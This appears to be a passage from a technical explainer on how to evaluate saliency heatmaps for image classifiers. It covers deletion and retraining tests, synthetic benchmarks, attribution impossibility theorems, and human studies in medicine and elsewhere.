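An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8 when half the pixels are restored, and then to 0.9 when all of them are, the insertion score is 0.65.

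Deletion scores are hard to compare between networks. A less confident network with probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05 would score 0.175, half of the 0.35 above, although its curve has the same shape. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which compares heatmaps for a model that answers questions about images, deals with this by rescaling the model's output. It measures what fraction of the way the output has moved from its value for the original image to its value for the blank image after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels.

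Even within one network, the score depends on how the test is run as well as on the heatmap. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists three test choices that matter: the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. If the network mistakes a wolf for a husky, a map for "husky" may score well when the test tracks "husky" and badly when it tracks "wolf".

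### Blanked images and two remedies

Removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. If the score falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network relied on, or it may be the large grey patch left behind. The fill colour also matters, since painting a black dog black removes only part of the evidence.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked a set of attribution methods on a ResNet and a ViT, using nine different fills for the removed pixels. On both networks, the ranking by deletion score changed so much with the fill that the paper calls the measure unreliable. Insertion gave steadier rankings on the ResNet but was more sensitive to the fill on the ViT. Deletion scores for a single fill are therefore weak evidence that one method beats another.

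Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which removes the most highlighted pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Retraining makes the missing pixels a familiar feature of the input. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the task requires. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods did about as badly in this test as a random order of pixels.

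However, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmap. Suppose a network recognises cars by their wheels alone, and an accurate heatmap highlights the wheels. When the wheels are removed from the images, a new network can learn to recognise cars by their windows. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the heatmap poorly even though it was right about the original network. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels are indispensable for the task, not whether a particular network used them. It also requires training a new network for every method and every amount of removal.

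Retraining creates another problem when the shape of the removed region gives away the class. If a heatmap always outlines the bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise the species from that hole, which keeps accuracy high even though the bird is gone.

ROAD (Remove and Debias) addresses this by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. The altered images also look more natural, so the test no longer needs retraining and applies to the original network again. But no replacement removes all the evidence and also looks natural for every image. A fill based on neighbouring pixels can restore some of the evidence it was meant to remove. For example, a hole in the middle of a striped coat may fill with something like the coat's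 colour.

### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can avoid the problem of replacement by creating images in which they control what matters. FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset, consists of computer-generated birds made from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch, and the drop in the score shows how much the network relies on the beak. A good heatmap should rank the parts in the same order as their score drops. CLEVR-XAI, an earlier benchmark, uses computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them, so the question determines which objects are relevant.

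The tasks by Yona and Greenfeld work similarly. They reason that a network can only be highly accurate if it relies on the object that determines the label. But they infer this reliance from the network's accuracy, and the network might have found a shortcut that they overlooked. The masked VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues offers stronger ground truth, because its zero weights guarantee that it can't use the bottom of the image.

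Even with full control over the images, the correct heatmap isn't always obvious. Suppose the left half of an image shows an object covered by a watermark, and the right half shows only the same watermark. The watermark varies from image to image and is unrelated to the class. If the object has a strength of 4 and the watermark a strength of 3, a network could subtract the right half from the left, 7 − 3 = 4, to recover the object's strength exactly. The right half alone carries no information about the class, but the network uses it to remove the watermark. A heatmap that highlights the right half is therefore faithful to the computation, yet a benchmark that labels only the object as relevant would mark it as wrong.

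Results on synthetic images also may not carry over to photographs, where evidence is more varied and parts of the scene often occur together. Failure on cartoon birds is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that works on them may still fail on the network and images someone wants to explain.

### An audit of four networks on wafer maps

The May 2026 study by Jia and colleagues shows how much a faithfulness score can depend on the test and the explanation method. It uses WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps that show which chips work and which are defective. About 173,000 of the maps are labeled with one of nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring of defects at the edge.

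Jia and colleagues trained four networks, three times each, on wafer maps of 64 by 64 pixels. Two were CNNs (DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules) and two were Transformers (Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny). They used attention rollout for the ViT and Grad-CAM for the other three, because they considered these the natural methods for each network. They then measured deletion scores by setting pixels to zero, which is also the value of the area outside the wafer on these maps.

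They repeated the test with pixels in random order and with heatmaps from RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). RISE treats the network as a black box. It covers random parts of the image, records the class's probability p for each masked version and averages the masks, weighted by these probabilities:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ · Mᵢ

Each mask M is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is covered. Suppose there are only two masks. With just the left half visible, the probability is 0.9, and with just the right half visible, it is 0.1. The map is then 0.45 on the left and 0.05 on the right. Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image, so RISE needs 4,000 forward passes for each image.

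The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better. The first column of scores averages three training runs per network, and the others come from one run each.

| Network and its own method | Pixels set to zero | Random order | RISE | Own method, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
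| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Judged only by the first column of scores, ViTs seem more explainable than CNNs. The difference is large, and it appeared in all three training runs and in eight of the nine classes. The ViT's lower accuracy doesn't explain it, since on 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, the ViT scored 0.216 and the others scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

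The RISE scores are inconsistent with that conclusion. With RISE applied to every network, they all lie between 0.091 and 0.130. In each network, a small set of pixels is enough to change the prediction, and RISE can find those pixels. The large differences in the first column therefore come mainly from the explanation methods. The same ViT scored 0.367 with its last-layer attention map and 0.492 with Grad-CAM, which is no better than random.

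That last figure is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on ViTs in general. Jia and colleagues took the map from the last Transformer layer, and their example map for the ViT is blank, as patch-averaged maps from the last block's output always are. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so the test would mostly measure the effect of an arbitrary pixel order.

The small images also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage on the other networks. Swin's last grid had only 2 by 2 cells, compared with the ViT's 16 by 16 patches, so its heatmap could do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer. The ResNet's heatmaps showed nearly the same bright area in the upper left for all nine classes. On these wafers, the two CNNs' Grad-CAM maps were no more faithful than a random order of pixels. The result could be different with larger images and finer grids.

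When pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, both CNNs ranked above both Transformers, although three of the four scores were close. Jia and colleagues suggest that a compact cluster of defects remains recognisable to the network after blurring, which penalises precise heatmaps like the ViT's because only a small area is removed at a time. They consider zero the better choice for wafers, where it represents an absent chip, but not for ordinary photographs.

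RISE's excellent scores also call for some caution, because it builds its heatmap by setting parts of the image to zero and recording the probability, which is almost the same operation the deletion test uses to score it. Jia and colleagues did not repeat the RISE test with blurring. Rollout gives every class the same map, but this didn't lower its score because the test tracked only the predicted class.

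The ranking changed again on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products. The networks, pretrained on ImageNet, had to separate good items from defective ones. Among the networks' own methods, Grad-CAM on the ResNet had the best deletion score (0.413) and rollout on the ViT had the worst (0.770). RISE no longer gave similar scores across networks. Its scores ranged from 0.656 for the ViT to 0.938 for DenseNet, and they were worse than Grad-CAM's on all three networks that used Grad-CAM.

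Jia and colleagues suspect the networks' different pretraining is responsible, but they tested only one training run. The fill may also have contributed, because a blank patch on a carpet can itself look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whatever the test removes. The ViT's maps had the worst deletion score but overlapped most with the marked defects (an IoU of 0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for the others).

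A claim that one architecture is more explainable than another therefore has to specify the explanation method, the dataset and what replaced the removed pixels. In this study, changing any one of these altered the ranking or eliminated most of the differences. A fair comparison would test every network with both its own explanation method and a black-box method shared by all, include a random order of pixels, and repeat the test with at least one other replacement for the removed pixels.

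### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some limits are proved mathematically rather than found by experiment. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study what someone can infer from an attribution about how a model would behave if a feature (one part of the input, such as a pixel) changed. Their theorems apply to attribution methods with two properties.

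- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image or an average over many images.
- **Linearity:** If a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

SHAP, the family of Shapley value methods that includes KernelSHAP, has both properties, and so do integrated gradients. For any such method, conclusions from the attributions can be no better than random guessing if the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks.

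A feature's attribution doesn't always show whether a slight increase in the feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models each take a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A outputs 2x, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 2. Model B's output rises from 0 to 4 at x = 0.5, then falls to 2 at x = 1. A complete attribution method has to assign the feature the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which is 2 − 0 = 2 for both models. But a slight increase in the feature at the input raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

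An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. If a third model's output rises to 4 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, the feature gets an attribution of zero, even though changing the feature would change the output. Someone checking whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, could wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

"Random guessing" here means predicting whether the output will rise without knowing anything about the model. Someone who guesses "rise" 70% of the time is right for 70% of the models whose output rises and for 30% of those whose output doesn't. The two rates add up to 1 whatever percentage the person chooses. The theorems show that a complete and linear attribution can't guarantee a higher sum.

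This is a statement about the worst case, and SHAP and integrated gradients don't mislead on simple enough models. If we know that a model is linear, with output wx, we can infer from an attribution of 2 at x = 1 that w is 2 and that the output will rise as x increases. The attributions also correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed.

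Plain gradients aren't complete, but they correctly predict whether a tiny increase in the input raises or lowers the output. In the example, the gradient at the input is 2 for model A, whose output rises, and −4 for model B, whose output falls. The gradient may not predict the effect of larger changes, since model B could start rising again just beyond x = 1. In the image experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, all the methods tested performed close to guessing, but Grad-CAM was not among them.

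The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM in its usual form, because the ReLU and the rescaling break completeness. Falling outside the theorems doesn't make Grad-CAM more reliable, as the two-cell models showed. The theorems don't cover attention rollout either, because it doesn't divide up an output. LRP is designed to come close to completeness, but whether it meets both conditions depends on which rules it uses.

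CAM avoids the problem for a better reason: it explains only the network's last step, from the final grid to the logit, which is linear. A cell's contribution therefore shows how the logit would change if that cell's activations doubled or vanished. The problem raised by the theorems returns when someone uses the map to predict the effect of changing the pixels, because the layers between the pixels and the grid are not linear.

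Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the example, running both models at x = 1.1 gives 2.2 for model A and 1.6 for model B, assuming model B's last slope continues. For a photograph, this means altering the fence or the stamp in several plausible ways and recording the class's score each time.

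## What people learn about a model from these pictures

Deletion and randomisation tests check how well a heatmap reflects the network, but not how people interpret it. Someone can misread a faithful map or learn something useful from a rough one. People mainly use heatmaps to find a model's faults, predict how it will behave on new images, or decide whether to trust a particular prediction. A map that helps with one use may not help with the others, so researchers need to test each separately.

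Such a test needs a control group that sees the same images and predictions without heatmaps. Otherwise we can't tell whether people learned from the maps or would have given the same answers without them. A second control group can see sham heatmaps unrelated to the model. If the sham maps work as well as the real ones, the benefit probably came from people paying closer attention.

### The human studies in the Grad-CAM paper

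Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether viewers could tell which class a picture explained. They chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes, made a picture for each class and asked 43 crowd workers which of the two classes each picture showed. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation.

Guessing would be right half the time, so it can serve as the baseline in place of a control group. With guided Grad-CAM, workers chose the right class about 11 percentage points more often than that, but they were still wrong in almost four cases out of ten. With guided backpropagation, they did no better than guessing, which fits the finding that its maps hardly depend on the class. The study shows that guided Grad-CAM pictures let people see some of the difference between two classes. It didn't test the plain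 coarse heatmap, or whether anyone learned how the network works.

The second study was about trust. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. For photographs that both networks classified correctly, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers a picture from each network. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

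The predictions were identical and the order was random, so the pictures must have influenced which network workers preferred. But most of the effect also appeared with guided backpropagation, whose maps are largely partial copies of the photograph. Workers may simply have trusted the network with the cleaner pictures. To rule this out, the study would have needed other pairs of networks, including some in which the less accurate one produced the cleaner pictures.

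In the Grad-CAM paper's best-known example, heatmaps helped find a fault in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search but was only 82% accurate on the test images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

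A classifier that used this shortcut, labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, would have been right for 85.5% of the training images, the average of 78% and 93%. With equal numbers of men and women in each class, it would have been right only half the time.

The team added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and in the published examples the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

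This is good evidence that the training data were at fault, but weaker evidence that the heatmaps were needed to discover it. The original network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, so someone who looked only at the errors might have reached the same conclusion, though nobody tested this. The paper describes the test set behind the 90% figure as more balanced but doesn't make clear whether the 82% comes from the same images, so the 8-point gain may not be a like-for-like comparison.

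### Predicting what the model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks and analysed the results of about 240 per task after removing uncooperative participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones.

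Some participants saw heatmaps while studying the examples, some saw only the predictions, and some saw sham maps that marked visually conspicuous areas without using the model. Nobody saw a heatmap during the test, when it could have revealed the answer even to participants who had learned nothing about the model.

A method's usefulness score is the accuracy of people who studied its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who saw only predictions, so a score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. In the last round of the first task, accuracy was 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without heatmaps, which gives a score of 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. The scores in the table combine all three rounds.

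| Heatmap studied | Huskies and wolves | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

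In the first task, the researchers had trained the classifier on biased photographs so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It misclassified half the images shown, so knowing what a wolf looks like was little help in predicting its answers. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly. The sham maps didn't, so closer attention can't explain the benefit.

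Only pixel gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave a significant improvement on the leaves, which most people can't tell apart. No method gave a significant improvement on the foxes. The researchers had picked kit foxes and red foxes because a ResNet-50 often confused them, and participants had to predict its mistakes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A highlighted patch of snow is enough to reveal that the model relies on the background. But if the model relies on the ears, the map may highlight ears for both species, and the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, colour or shape matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. With only three tasks this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the purpose of methods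 such as Finer-CAM, which are designed to find regions that separate similar classes.

The same study found a weak relationship between usefulness and deletion scores. Methods that did better on the deletion test were, if anything, less useful to people. This could mean that deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, or that people couldn't use the more faithful maps. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

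### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

Knowing how a model tends to behave is different from recognising that its current answer is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether people could recognise wrong answers, with 950 crowd workers, 50 for each combination of method and task. They tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs and on 200 bird species, which few participants could identify themselves.

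In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four heatmaps of the same image, each for a different class, and chose the one for the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps, and also asked them which of the four classes the network had predicted.

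| Result with Grad-CAM | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the network's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

Participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If half of the bird predictions were wrong, they would judge correctly only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

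The last two rows help explain why. When the network misclassified a bird, participants could often tell from the heatmaps which class it had chosen, but they identified the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing (25%). A Grad-CAM map doesn't show whether the support for a class is mistaken, so the map for a wrong answer can look as convincing as the map for a right one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. The agreement task doesn't establish this, because it had no group without heatmaps. People may believe a computer's answer by default, so 67.2% could be the normal level of belief or even an improvement on it. The researchers compared results with guessing because a group with neither heatmaps nor class names would have had nothing to go on. That is reasonable for choosing among four classes, but a comparison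 with guessing doesn't measure how much people trust a model to begin with.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) is mainly about models that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, since people use such scales differently. This objection applies less to the distinction task, where participants only had to choose one of four maps.

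People also valued explanations more than their performance on the tasks justified. Across the four methods in HIVE, participants would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. They also rated their own understanding lower after they learned how well they had done. So a user's satisfaction with a heatmap is poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

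### Finding a fault nobody suspects

The husky classifier had a fault that was visible in most of its images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a harder case, in which users don't know what fault to look for and may not see an image that contains it. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training images as a shortcut.

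To test whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images of other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class it had accompanied in training. If 90 out of 100 switch, the score is 0.9. They treated networks above 0.85 as defective and networks below 0.1 as sound, so they knew which networks relied on the shortcut before drawing any heatmap.

They tested pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. When an X-ray contained the tag, the defective networks' heatmaps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, measured with SSIM as in the randomisation tests. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background.

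The sound networks' heatmaps also highlighted the tag, and their similarity to the same ideal map ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to suspect that the network uses it, but doesn't prove it. Adding or removing the tag and running the network again is a more direct check, and is how the researchers identified the defective networks.

If an X-ray has no tag, a heatmap can't highlight one. The researchers therefore compared the defective and sound networks on ordinary images, reasoning that a user would get no warning if the maps looked alike. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was high for guided backpropagation (0.75) but weak by the paper's own scale for the other three methods (0.35 to 0.39), so those maps did differ. But a user normally has no sound network to compare with, and an unusual map doesn't show which shortcut caused it.

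*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may. However, a person may not notice a measurable difference between two sets of maps.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog breed classifier. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. A control group saw only predictions.

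Among participants who got no warning, the median rating for the defective model was 4 in the control group and 3 in the group that saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. The warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad group's rating any further. The only group that rejected the defective model, with a median of 2, had both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

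The study suggests that heatmaps are better for checking a suspicion about a model than for forming one, though it doesn't show how people would have done with Grad-CAM. Someone who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can select X-rays with tags and draw the heatmap for the class the tags accompany, as the paper recommends.

Specialists who know their images well may notice more. Reid and Arandjelović (2026), in *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?*, trained networks to recognise motifs such as eagles on ancient coins, using auction descriptions as labels. They made heatmaps by altering parts of the image and measuring how the output changed. On coins showing Jupiter on a chair with an eagle on one outstretched arm, the CNN's map highlighted the back of the chair instead of the eagle. Many coins labelled "eagle" have this design, so the chair is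 useful evidence for the label.

The heatmaps for each motif's CNN mostly highlighted the same part of the coin, whatever the coin showed. For cornucopias (horns of plenty), this was the top right, where they usually appear. The CNN generally missed cornucopias large enough to fill the coin, which also suggests that it relied on location. Such agreement between a heatmap and a pattern of errors is stronger evidence than the heatmap alone.

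The ViT recognised most motifs more accurately than the CNN, with test accuracy of 80% versus 74% for cornucopias, but its maps were harder to interpret. They varied so much between similar coins that the researchers could find few patterns in them. Readable heatmaps may simply mean that a network follows a crude rule.

### Heatmaps and chest X-rays

Medicine is one of the main proposed uses for heatmaps, and chest X-rays are a common test case. Radiologists can outline the visible signs of a disease, and researchers can compare the heatmaps with those outlines.

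In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with such outlines and with human experts doing the same task. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM trailed the experts most on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from a map with a coarse grid.

When a heatmap matches the outlines poorly, it may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something other than the disease. We can't tell which from the outlines. In either case, a clinician trying to locate the disease has reason to avoid the heatmap, but someone checking the network needs to know why the match is poor.

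One response is to build the explanation into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies the patches of an X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is part of the calculation. It was almost as accurate as a conventional CNN on the ten conditions in the dataset of outlines, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.907 compared with 0.908. This area is the probability that a random X-ray with a condition scores higher than a random one without it.

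Small studies can make localisation look much better. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an average IoU of 0.82 between CAM heatmaps and the pneumonia areas that experts had marked. Two areas of equal size reach this score when they share about 90% of their pixels. But the average comes from only 20 images, and pneumonia often covers a large area, which is easier for a coarse map to match than a small nodule.

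Heatmaps have also helped to expose a shortcut that networks learned from real chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately. Besides the lungs, the heatmaps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body and areas near the image's edges. These features can differ between hospitals, and the positive and negative training images came from different sources, so the networks could have been recognizing the source rather than the disease. They did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which supports this suspicion independently of the heatmaps.

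To find out whether heatmaps help doctors, researchers have to measure the doctors' decisions. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* did this with three radiologists and 912 CT images. Accuracy was 96.7% without heatmaps (about 30 errors) and 99.9% with Grad-CAM (about one error). Reading time fell by about a quarter.

However, the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they had already seen the images. A heatmap that marks a tumour also shows that the model has detected one, and knowing this could help even if the highlighted region were wrong. Three readers are too few to show how much the benefit varies between doctors.

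A better design would vary the order and compare three conditions: images alone, images with the model's prediction, and images with both the prediction and a heatmap. The difference between the last two is the effect of the heatmap. The set should also include enough wrong predictions to test whether heatmaps help doctors reject them, since HIVE suggests that heatmaps help least when the model is wrong.

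### Comparing heatmaps with human gaze

Some researchers compare heatmaps with where people look. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues took a model that answers questions about images and compared its Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. Across 1,374 question-image pairs, the average rank correlation was 0.136, which is above chance but very weak.

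Stefani and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026. It covers a CNN (ResNet-50), a ViT and Vision Mamba, which uses a recurrent calculation instead of attention to pass information in both directions along the sequence of patches. The gaze data come from 25 people comparing and identifying birds, 20 people looking freely at faces, and one radiologist reading chest X-rays. None of the networks was trained on gaze data.

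The team rescaled each heatmap P and gaze map Q so that its values add up to 1, then compared them in several ways. One is the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The sums run over all pixels. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Another measure is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two maps are bright and dark in the same places. Each cell of the table gives the similarity and then the correlation for the test images.

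| Network and heatmap method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| ViT, LRP | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| ViT with frozen layers, LRP | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, LRP | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

The CNN's maps matched human gaze best on birds and faces. On chest X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps had the highest similarity to human gaze, but their correlation with it was about zero. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the maps cover the right region with the wrong intensities.

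A simpler explanation is that both maps spread over most of the image. Suppose an image has four areas, a radiologist's gaze is divided among them as (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2), and the heatmap is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The similarity is about 0.99, although the correlation is zero. If both maps were concentrated on the same small region, the correlation would normally be clearly positive. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate network on the X-rays, at 63.55%, compared with 78.50% for ResNet-50 and 81.31% for the ViT.

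The results don't show that one architecture is more human-like than another, because the heatmap method changes with the architecture. On the X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised the similarity for the same ResNet-50 from 0.55 to 0.74, a larger difference than the one between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and the ViT.

More human-like maps also didn't mean better predictions. In the frozen ViT, training changed only the classifier and the CLS token. On X-rays, its maps were more similar to the radiologist's gaze than those of the fully trained ViT (0.65 compared with 0.48), but its predictions were less accurate (73.83% compared with 81.31%). Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing may give more meaningful explanations in medical imaging, but the evidence is weak because the correlation with gaze was lower with freezing (−0.04 compared with 0.16).

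Differences between a model's maps and human gaze are not necessarily faults. On faces, people mostly looked at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the CNN's maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. The network had to classify expressions, and the mouth is useful for that, but the people had no task. Stefani and colleagues state that they don't consider a model better because it resembles human behaviour.

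Agreement between a heatmap and human gaze measures the heatmap's plausibility, because gaze is recorded independently of the model and contains no information about it.

When a network relies on a shortcut, an unfaithful heatmap can score higher than a faithful one. Suppose a radiologist looks only at the lungs, while a network bases its prediction entirely on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. A faithful heatmap would highlight only the tag, which doesn't overlap with the radiologist's gaze map, so its similarity would be 0. A method that outlines the lungs on every X-ray, without using the network, could get a similarity of 1.
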